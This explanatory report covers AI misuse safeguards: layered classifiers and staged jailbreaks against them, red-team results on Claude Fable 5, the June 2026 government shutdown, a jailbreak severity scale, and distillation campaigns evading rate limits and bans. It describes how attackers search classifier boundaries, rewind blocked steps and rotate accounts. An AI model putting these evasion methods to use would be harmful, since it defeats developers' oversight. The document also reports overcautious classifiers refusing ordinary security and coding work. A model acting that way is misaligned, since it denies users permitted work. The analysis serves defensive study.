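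The defence was probably weaker than a commercial one, since its filters used smaller models and less specialised training. But it had the advantage of being allowed to block up to 15% of harmless requests, which no commercial service could accept. The researchers recommend that developers make every refusal look the same and take the same time, so that attackers cannot tell which layer stopped them. This would make a staged attack harder, but the 33% result suggests that it would not prevent one.

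Davies and colleagues likewise attacked the layers separately, using a jailbreak found by humans to get past the model's refusals and an automated search to get past the classifier. Adding layers therefore increases the attacker's work by much less than one would expect from multiplying the layers' failure rates.

### Expert time per jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also compares how long the institute's own experts needed to jailbreak two leading models released six months apart. For the older model, an expert found a universal jailbreak for biological requests in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The newer model required a new attack and more than seven hours, about forty times as much effort. By the time of the report, the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

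The improvement was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies (2025) describes one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the gains to companies' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak. He calls time a rough measure. It depends on who is attacking and is of little use for judging an attack that runs unattended.

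More recent figures are still in hours. In the spring of 2026, The Decoder reported that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. GPT-5.6 was released that summer. The security company Penligent reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for it in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. These figures concern hacking, so they do not show whether the biological safeguards behind the seven-hour figure have become stronger or weaker.

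OpenAI also let the institute's testers see its exact policy wording, its safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts as they arrived. Real attackers lack this access and would probably need longer.

OpenAI now automates the search as well. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks. The best one initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. When OpenAI switched off blocking, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability.

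Outside tests show that the price of a jailbreak still depends heavily on the developer. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported FAR.AI's tests of four leading models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released behind safety classifiers, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, withstood every attack. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI used about 1,500 attacks, assembled mostly from public jailbreaks, and deliberately left out adaptive ones, so the two stronger models were not tested against the kind of search that beat their predecessors.

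A better measure than expert hours is how protection changes as the attacker makes more attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a measure for a model released in September 2026. In this test, automated attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and with a budget of n attempts the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models on the test, which OpenAI ran without its classifiers to measure the model's refusals alone. In separate cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement for a single attempt, but Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve.

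### Monitoring across queries

Davies and colleagues doubt that better judgment of individual queries can stop their attack, because it exploits a general property of learned classifiers. They recommend that developers also monitor batches of queries for suspicious patterns, since the search is hard to recognise from a single query but conspicuous across many.

At the 0.05% refusal rate of Constitutional Classifiers++, a customer with only harmless requests would have to send about two million queries to collect 1,000 refusals. An attacker who had half of all queries blocked would reach 1,000 refusals after 2,000 queries, which would cost about $1 at the price of the search against Anthropic. But refusal rates vary among real customers, and a virologist's legitimate work may set off many more flags than most people's. The operator therefore still needs a way to distinguish a specialist from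 an attacker.

A classifier that judges each query separately is friction, because the attacker can keep trying. In its threat model for biological misuse, OpenAI likewise expects frequent refusals or bans to create "meaningful friction" for someone who needs repeated help. When the operator monitors batches of queries and acts on what it finds, the classifier also becomes part of detection and response. The attacker cannot easily avoid leaving evidence, because learning anything requires queries close to the classifier's decision boundary, and the classifier will flag many of them.

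OpenAI has taken steps in this direction with Astra. It improved its safeguards' use of context from several conversations and trained the model to refuse more requests from users who would count as potentially high risk under OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). A classifier that becomes stricter with suspicious users also makes the search harder, because the boundary between allowed and blocked requests shifts during the search.

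Batch monitoring has to link the queries of one search, even if the attacker spreads them over thousands of accounts or several weeks. It also has to work quickly, because a finished jailbreak sets off far fewer flags than the search that produced it. If the operator bans the searching accounts only after the search succeeds, the attacker can use the jailbreak from a new account, unless the operator has also found the jailbreak in its records and trained the classifier to block it.

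## Claude Fable 5: a public model behind safety classifiers

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its most capable model so far in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. Both have the same weights, the trained parameters that determine what a model can do, so Fable 5 has the hacking skills of Mythos 5 and only its safeguards keep customers from using them. The most important safeguards are classifiers, and an automated search had already beaten classifiers of the same general kind for $330.

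### How the fallback works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a two-stage check modelled on Constitutional Classifiers++. A probe screens all traffic, and a separate classifier checks whatever the probe flags. Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that its own automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts through tools, because those make widespread abuse possible. Other classifiers cover biology, chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers.

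When the classifiers flag a request, most of Anthropic's products send it to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and tell the user. The user can then get only what Opus 4.8 can provide. Anthropic's capability tests, run without Fable's safeguards, show how much less that is than what Fable could provide.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws | 88.4% of trials | 8.8% of trials |
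| ExploitBench: average steps reached, out of 16, towards a full exploit | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| Unknown flaws in open-source software that let the model write to memory, or worse | 32.4% of targets | 18.2% of targets |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The fallback removes most of the model's ability to build exploits but very little of its ability to reproduce a flaw from a description. This difference mattered when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about what a jailbreak of Fable 5 had revealed.

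Once the classifier flags a request, a fixed rule routes it to the fallback, and a persuasive prompt cannot change that. The routing is therefore hard enforcement, but the classifier that triggers it is friction, because it relies on learned judgment. If it fails to recognise a harmful request, the attacker gets an answer from the full model.

Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired consistently in every cyber evaluation. On ExploitBench, which allows 300 turns per run, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in these evaluations, so the conclusion applies to people who ask openly.

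Flagged requests also still get answers from a fallback model that is easier to jailbreak. In *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, says he used a less capable Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine". The developer and blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, the September update, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. An outright block would have stopped those attacks. But with the fallback, a security professional whose harmless question is flagged gets a useful answer instead of a refusal.

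Telling users about each fallback gives attackers the feedback that an adaptive attack needs. Anthropic at first hid one of Fable's safeguards, which made the model less effective at helping users develop frontier language models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reported two days after the launch that Anthropic had apologised and made the safeguard visible after an outcry. Attackers find it harder to search for a way around a hidden safeguard, but honest customers cannot tell whether a poor answer comes from the model's limits or from the safeguard.

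### Tests before release

Anthropic gave testers hacking tasks, such as exploiting flaws and writing ransomware, that its older models could usually complete, so if a tester failed, the safeguards were the likely reason. The company counted universal jailbreaks separately from jailbreaks that worked on only one task.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
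| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5.4% of tasks completed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on another | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
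| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No ransomware |

The bounty's 1,000 hours are better evidence about human attackers than about automated ones. Participants had no programmatic access to the model, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Their 100,000 attempts were less than a sixth of the number of queries in the automated search against Anthropic's older classifiers.

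Rewinding helps attackers greatly on long tasks. Suppose each step has an independent 95% chance of getting past the classifier. A 100-step task then has about a 0.6% chance of finishing without a block, but an attacker who can go back and retry each blocked step needs only about 105 attempts in total. In practice the steps are not independent, because a classifier that reads the whole conversation has more evidence as the conversation grows. 10a Labs found that the classifiers recognised the pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared together.

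Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind and try again, so its results are more informative about cheap, repeated attempts. It used a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without trained refusals. The attacker tried to steer the target model through short hacking tasks and could split them into smaller pieces. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, it succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. If the runs cost the same, each completed task costs about ten times as much on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8.

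Some of these tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic does not regard the remaining 5% as a significant weakness. It is unclear whether more runs would raise that figure. The successes may come from a few borderline tasks that the classifiers nearly always allow, or from occasional luck on many tasks, in which case retrying would get more tasks past the classifiers.

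Trajectory Labs also spent about five days trying Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search that had beaten the earlier classifiers. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging for Anthropic, but five days is a short trial, since a researcher at another company took several weeks to reproduce the method with help.

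The UK AI Security Institute made the most worrying progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, though not to complete long tasks reliably. The institute was still working on the jailbreak when Fable 5 came out. It warned that the time spent did not measure how robust the safeguards were compared with others, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks in a short testing period.

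An outside study from the same month, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), had similar results. It tested 7,826 harmful requests across ten categories, with hundreds of thousands of automated attempts. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted after each failure.

### Slow and costly enough to detect

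At launch, Anthropic accepted that it probably could not prevent all universal jailbreaks. It aimed to make any that remained "sufficiently slow and costly" that it could detect and stop them before attackers used them at scale. In the system card, Anthropic said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks similarly told SC Media that such protections are "speed bumps rather than barricades".

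Anthropic therefore uses friction to gain time to detect attacks and respond to them. It began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. The company said this policy hurts it with customers.

The plan's success depends on how many times an attacker can reuse a jailbreak before Anthropic notices. Suppose an expert takes five eight-hour days to find one, at an illustrative $200 an hour, for a total of $8,000. If Anthropic blocks the jailbreak after one attack, that attack costs $8,000 plus the cost of running the model. If the jailbreak lasts for a hundred attacks, finding it adds only $80 to the cost of each. This potential for reuse makes a universal jailbreak dangerous. Anthropic can make one much less valuable by responding quickly, even if its classifiers are no harder to fool.

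### From jailbreak claims to a shutdown

Shortly after the launch, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained harmful material on hacking and chemistry. He also published what he said was the model's system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives it. Anthropic replied that the examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

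A report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had far greater consequences. Amazon's researchers found a way past the safeguards and notified Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

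The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. The letter required the company to get government approval before offering Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

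Withdrawing a model is hard enforcement, since no prompt can jailbreak a service that is not running, but it also ends every legitimate use. The order targeted foreign nationals, but Anthropic lacked the identity checks to apply it more narrowly, so the shutdown was worldwide.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's

The government did not publish its order or its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time, so its case has to be pieced together from officials' remarks, many of them anonymous. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported the administration's view that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Officials also complained about Anthropic's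 response. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

Kessler, a Commerce Department official, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global reported.

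Anthropic disputed both the danger and the account of its behaviour. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers if the same standard applied to everyone. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

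Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 June. It acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic had given the same problems to other models, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws. Every model it tested, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

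The public evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic. If a much weaker model can write the same demonstration, the jailbreak did not give its users the special abilities of Mythos 5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. However, Anthropic's comparison is not independent, and it covers only what Amazon had demonstrated, so it cannot show whether the same technique would have worked on something more dangerous. Accounts of who refused what on 12 June contradict each other, and no public record settles the matter.

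### A new classifier and a wider margin

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, this classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company said that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

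The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifiers would stop an attacker who changes the technique after each block. Even if the attacker changed nothing, a 1% miss rate would mean about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through. Anthropic's better argument is that those misses would be harmless.

Anthropic bases this argument on what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. A jailbreak that moves the boundary slightly gives access to routine work inside the margin but not to the dangerous requests beyond it. Fable 5 launched with a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic judged that every jailbreak reported by the end of June fell within it.

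A wider margin makes it harder, but not impossible, for attackers to get something dangerous. It also makes small jailbreaks more common, because the classifier is meant to block more harmless requests and misses some of them. A government or newspaper that counts jailbreaks without considering what they allow could therefore conclude that a more cautious model is less safe.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

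Anthropic responded to the episode by proposing a common way to judge jailbreaks, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score combines four factors, as Anthropic explains:

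- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. If this is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
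- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work scores zero.

Discoverability and ease of weaponisation measure friction. Discoverability covers the effort of obtaining a technique, which an attacker does once, while ease of weaponisation covers the effort of each use. Anthropic writes that for ease of weaponisation, "higher scores mean less friction". Capability gain and breadth measure what the attacker gets, although breadth also affects friction, because a technique that works on many tasks spreads the effort of finding it across them.

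In the scale's terms, the June dispute was mainly about capability gain. Anthropic said the Amazon technique added nothing to what other models could do, which would score zero on that factor and rank as CJS-0. Officials claimed it opened the full abilities of Mythos 5, which would score close to the maximum on the same factor. The two sides could have tested the capability gain together before the order.

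Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would add no capability today. As other developers' models improve, more of what Fable 5 blocks will become available elsewhere, and jailbreaks of its classifiers will become less severe even if the classifiers don't change.

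The friction scores can become outdated in the opposite direction. Anthropic's outline of the scale gives a low weaponisation score to a jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries, but automation makes retries easy. Boundary Point Jailbreaking took months of specialist research, so it might have scored zero for discoverability when it was new. Anyone with working code could then have run a search for a few hundred dollars. The rules let assessors raise a final score when they think the formula understates the risk, but never lower it. Assessors would need to do this whenever a model can do the work that the formula counts as human effort.

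Anthropic said it would begin deploying preliminary measures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It is also creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and has opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### The cost to legitimate work

At launch, the classifiers triggered a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes everyone who uses Fable 5 for essays, spreadsheets and ordinary programming, and security workers are affected much more. Anthropic deliberately blocks penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's systems with permission, along with bug bounty work and exploit development. A tester with a contract and a criminal can send the same technical request, and Anthropic expects to keep blocking both until it can better identify trustworthy users.

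The classifiers also blocked work that Anthropic wanted to allow. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that Fable 5 rejected anything remotely connected to cybersecurity, even reading a blog post. According to SC Media, the security researcher Matt Suiche found that it rejected a request to "write secure code". The classifier added after the shutdown flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A safeguard that keeps defenders from fixing their software can leave that software easier to attack.

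Some users concluded that the model itself had got worse after its return in July. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking company found that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic itself reported that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1, which has identical weights, on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical command-line work. The difference came from cyber safeguards triggered by tasks that involved no hacking.

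Anthropic has since relaxed some of the restrictions. Fable 5 initially sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including ordinary health questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5.1 also allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though Anthropic still intends it to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5. Allowing these searches is consistent with the evidence from June that much weaker models could find the same flaws.

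Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, keeps the two-product design. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version. Organisations that need the blocked abilities for security or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes, which Anthropic recently expanded.

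## Account bans and rate limits against mass copying of models

A company can copy a model's skills through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Unlike a jailbreaker, who wants answers the developer meant to withhold, the company can mostly use answers the developer sells to everyone, as long as it collects enough of them. Refusals and misuse classifiers do little to stop this, because most of the requests look harmless individually. Developers therefore depend heavily on rate limits and bans.

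In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions or carries out tasks, and a developer trains a weaker "student" model on the results. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competitors. Anthropic argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so it regards unauthorised copying as a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

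Copying a wide range of skills takes very many answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes attackers querying a model millions of times to build a training dataset. Smaller sets can still be useful. According to Lawfare, Google reported a case involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train an already capable model from Alibaba.

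### The campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers whose networks of accounts spread requests across Anthropic's service and other companies' cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

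| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | What gave the campaign away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers | Shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns, coordinated timing |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Technical details of requests that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Technical details of requests, and timing that matched its product plans |

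The prompts also showed signs of copying. A single request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks ordinary, but Anthropic saw variations on such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

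These numbers come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them chips. However, TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* notes that OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee eleven days before Anthropic's accusation.

Anthropic responded by building classifiers to detect signs of distillation and tools to detect coordination across large numbers of accounts. It began sharing technical clues with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which were the most common routes to a fraudulent account. Finally, it started work on making Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers.

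### One account and twenty thousand

If a rate limit allows each account 100 requests a day, one account would need about 438 years to collect 16 million answers, but 20,000 accounts would need eight days. The limit still binds each account, but it is only friction for their owner, and every added account shortens the delay.

The accounts in Anthropic's figures averaged about 670 exchanges each over the entire campaigns. A programmer working with an AI agent could send that many requests in a few days, so a limit low enough to hamper the copying would also hamper many paying customers.

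Bans also force the operator to replace accounts. If an account can send q queries before the developer catches it, a campaign of Q queries takes Q/q accounts. The table shows the number of accounts needed for campaigns of several sizes.

| Queries wanted | Accounts needed if each lasts 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
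| 16 million | 160,000 | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| 151 million | 1,510,000 | 151,000 | 15,100 |

The protection depends on how much each account costs. If each cost $1, 24,000 accounts would add $24,000 to the cost of the campaigns, or 0.15 cents per exchange. At $1,000 each, they would add $24 million, or $1.50 per exchange.

Moonshot's campaign shows how much an account's lifetime matters. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which works out to an average of at least 3,400 exchanges per account, about five times the overall average. Moonshot also used several types of account and several routes to Claude, which Anthropic says made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

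### Linking the accounts

A developer that can link accounts can ban each one sooner, because evidence from one account counts against the others. Suppose a developer needs to see 10,000 suspicious queries before it is confident that someone is copying its model. If it judges accounts separately, each can send 10,000 queries before it is banned, and a campaign of 16 million queries needs 1,600 accounts. If it can link accounts in groups of 1,000, it sees 10,000 queries once each account in a group has sent ten, and can ban the whole group. The same campaign would then need 1.6 million accounts.

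An operator can respond by splitting its accounts into groups that appear unrelated. In groups of ten, each account would last 1,000 queries, and the campaign would need 16,000 accounts. But each group would need its own payment method, registration details and network addresses. When a provider links accounts, it therefore makes each account more expensive and also reduces the number of queries it can make before being banned.

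Some of the clues are much easier to hide than others. Software can vary the timing of requests at almost no cost, and a language model can reword a prompt thousands of times. Separate payment cards cost more. The subject of the requests is probably the hardest to disguise, because a company that wants to copy Claude's coding skills has to ask for a lot of code. It can add unrelated requests as cover, but it has to pay for them unless it has real customers who supply them, as the reseller with 20,000 accounts did.

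Developers can also look for accounts whose activity doesn't look human. In September 2026, according to CyberInsider, US agencies advised them to watch for round-the-clock automated activity, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and consumer subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business. These signs don't prove that someone is copying a model, because a company that tests AI models may also send repetitive prompts all night from many accounts and pay for them with one card.

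### Operators who come back

The campaigns continued after Anthropic's changes in February. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). If all the accounts had been active for two months, each would have averaged fewer than 20 exchanges a day, which few rate limits would stop.

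By September, Anthropic was reporting nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, 151 million of them by Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). These totals may include exchanges Anthropic had already disclosed, and better detection may explain some of the increase. Even so, the bans and new checks did not end large campaigns.

Anthropic found that the resellers' networks replaced each banned account with a new one. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns published on 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) reported that when a developer blocks one route to a model, the operators' software automatically switches to another. A ban therefore removes an account or a route but hardly interrupts the work of an operator with such software.

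The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies presented the government's awareness as an inference and gave no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns.

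Moonshot is the clearest example of a company returning. The agencies say it extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, despite the model's classifier against distillation. Anthropic released Fable 5 more than three months after it had publicly named Moonshot and described the technical details that exposed its employees. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, includes only one misuse case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and that case was also distillation.

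Grey-market prices suggest that replacement accounts are still cheap. The agencies describe resellers known as "transfer stations", which according to SecureWorld charge a fraction of the official price for access. They could hardly do so if every ban cost them a lot. Part of the discount probably comes from sharing, since the agencies say that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. Each answer costs less when more people use the same flat-fee monthly subscription, so a strict limit on each account would directly raise the cost per answer.

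A payment card or phone number makes an account somewhat harder to replace, and a verified identity could make it much harder, because an operator cannot generate real people with software. A developer can also give new accounts a small allowance that grows over months of normal use, although honest new customers would have to wait as well. A banned operator then loses an allowance that took months to build and is harder to replace in bulk than phone numbers.

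No single developer sees a whole campaign when the operator splits it among Claude, GPT and Gemini and accesses them through several cloud platforms. The agencies therefore want companies to compare what they find. SecureWorld notes that competing AI developers have no established way to do this at the scale the agencies want, and that the agencies proposed neither an organiser nor legal protections for participants.

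### Worse answers instead of bans

The agencies also recommend that developers quietly alter the answers they give suspected copiers, for example by having the model reason less deeply or by sending the request to a weaker model. An operator who doesn't notice the change keeps paying for poor training data, whereas a ban would prompt them to open another account. The agencies acknowledge that the companies they accuse already check the quality of the answers they receive, partly to detect such countermeasures. An operator could send the same question from an old account and a new one and compare the results.

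This works only if it is kept secret, and the secrecy is also the main objection to it. SecureWorld points out that legitimate customers who use the model heavily may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers without being told. Anthropic had faced the same problem in June, when it apologised for a hidden safeguard in Fable 5 and made the safeguard visible.

### What a late ban still prevents

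Copying a model requires many answers, while a single jailbreak may give an attacker everything needed for a harmful act. If a developer blocks 90% of a copying campaign's queries, the copier gets a tenth of the data. A classifier that blocks 90% of independent jailbreak attempts still leaves an attacker who makes 30 attempts with about a 96% chance of at least one success. Imperfect detection is therefore much more useful against copying. It can also help without being immediate, whereas a ban after a successful jailbreak prevents little.

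Bans cannot recover answers that a company has already collected. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation lets a team get repeated use from one expensive query, since it can keep a good answer and train on it again. Bans also do little when a small dataset is enough. At the average output of the accounts Anthropic found in February, eight accounts would be enough to collect the Shanghai researchers' 5,000 answers.

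People disagree about how much damage the copying does. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for an investigation, which AsiaOne published in November as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters also noted that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

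Chinese officials deny that distillation is an attack. At a meeting with US officials in Chengdu in July, they defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. After the September advisory, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. That description of the technique is fair, but it does not address the complaint about fake accounts and broken terms of service.

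The American case also has weak points. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in early 2025, and neither of those two models was available until after the middle of that year. DeepSeek could not have used them to train the original R1, though it may have used them for later versions of V3. To measure what distillation contributed, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers, and only the Chinese companies have the data to do that for their own models.

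## Identity checks and vetted access to cyber-capable models

Verifying a customer's identity makes a banned account harder to replace. OpenAI and Anthropic also use verified identity to decide what a customer may ask of models that can write exploits. A hired tester and an intruder can request an exploit in the same words, and either can easily claim to have permission.

A cautious developer that judges only the wording of a request therefore blocks a lot of honest work. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code about new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer records a change to code. Anthropic's cyber safeguards blocked the question. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal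 rates across the leading models.

### The argument for access controls

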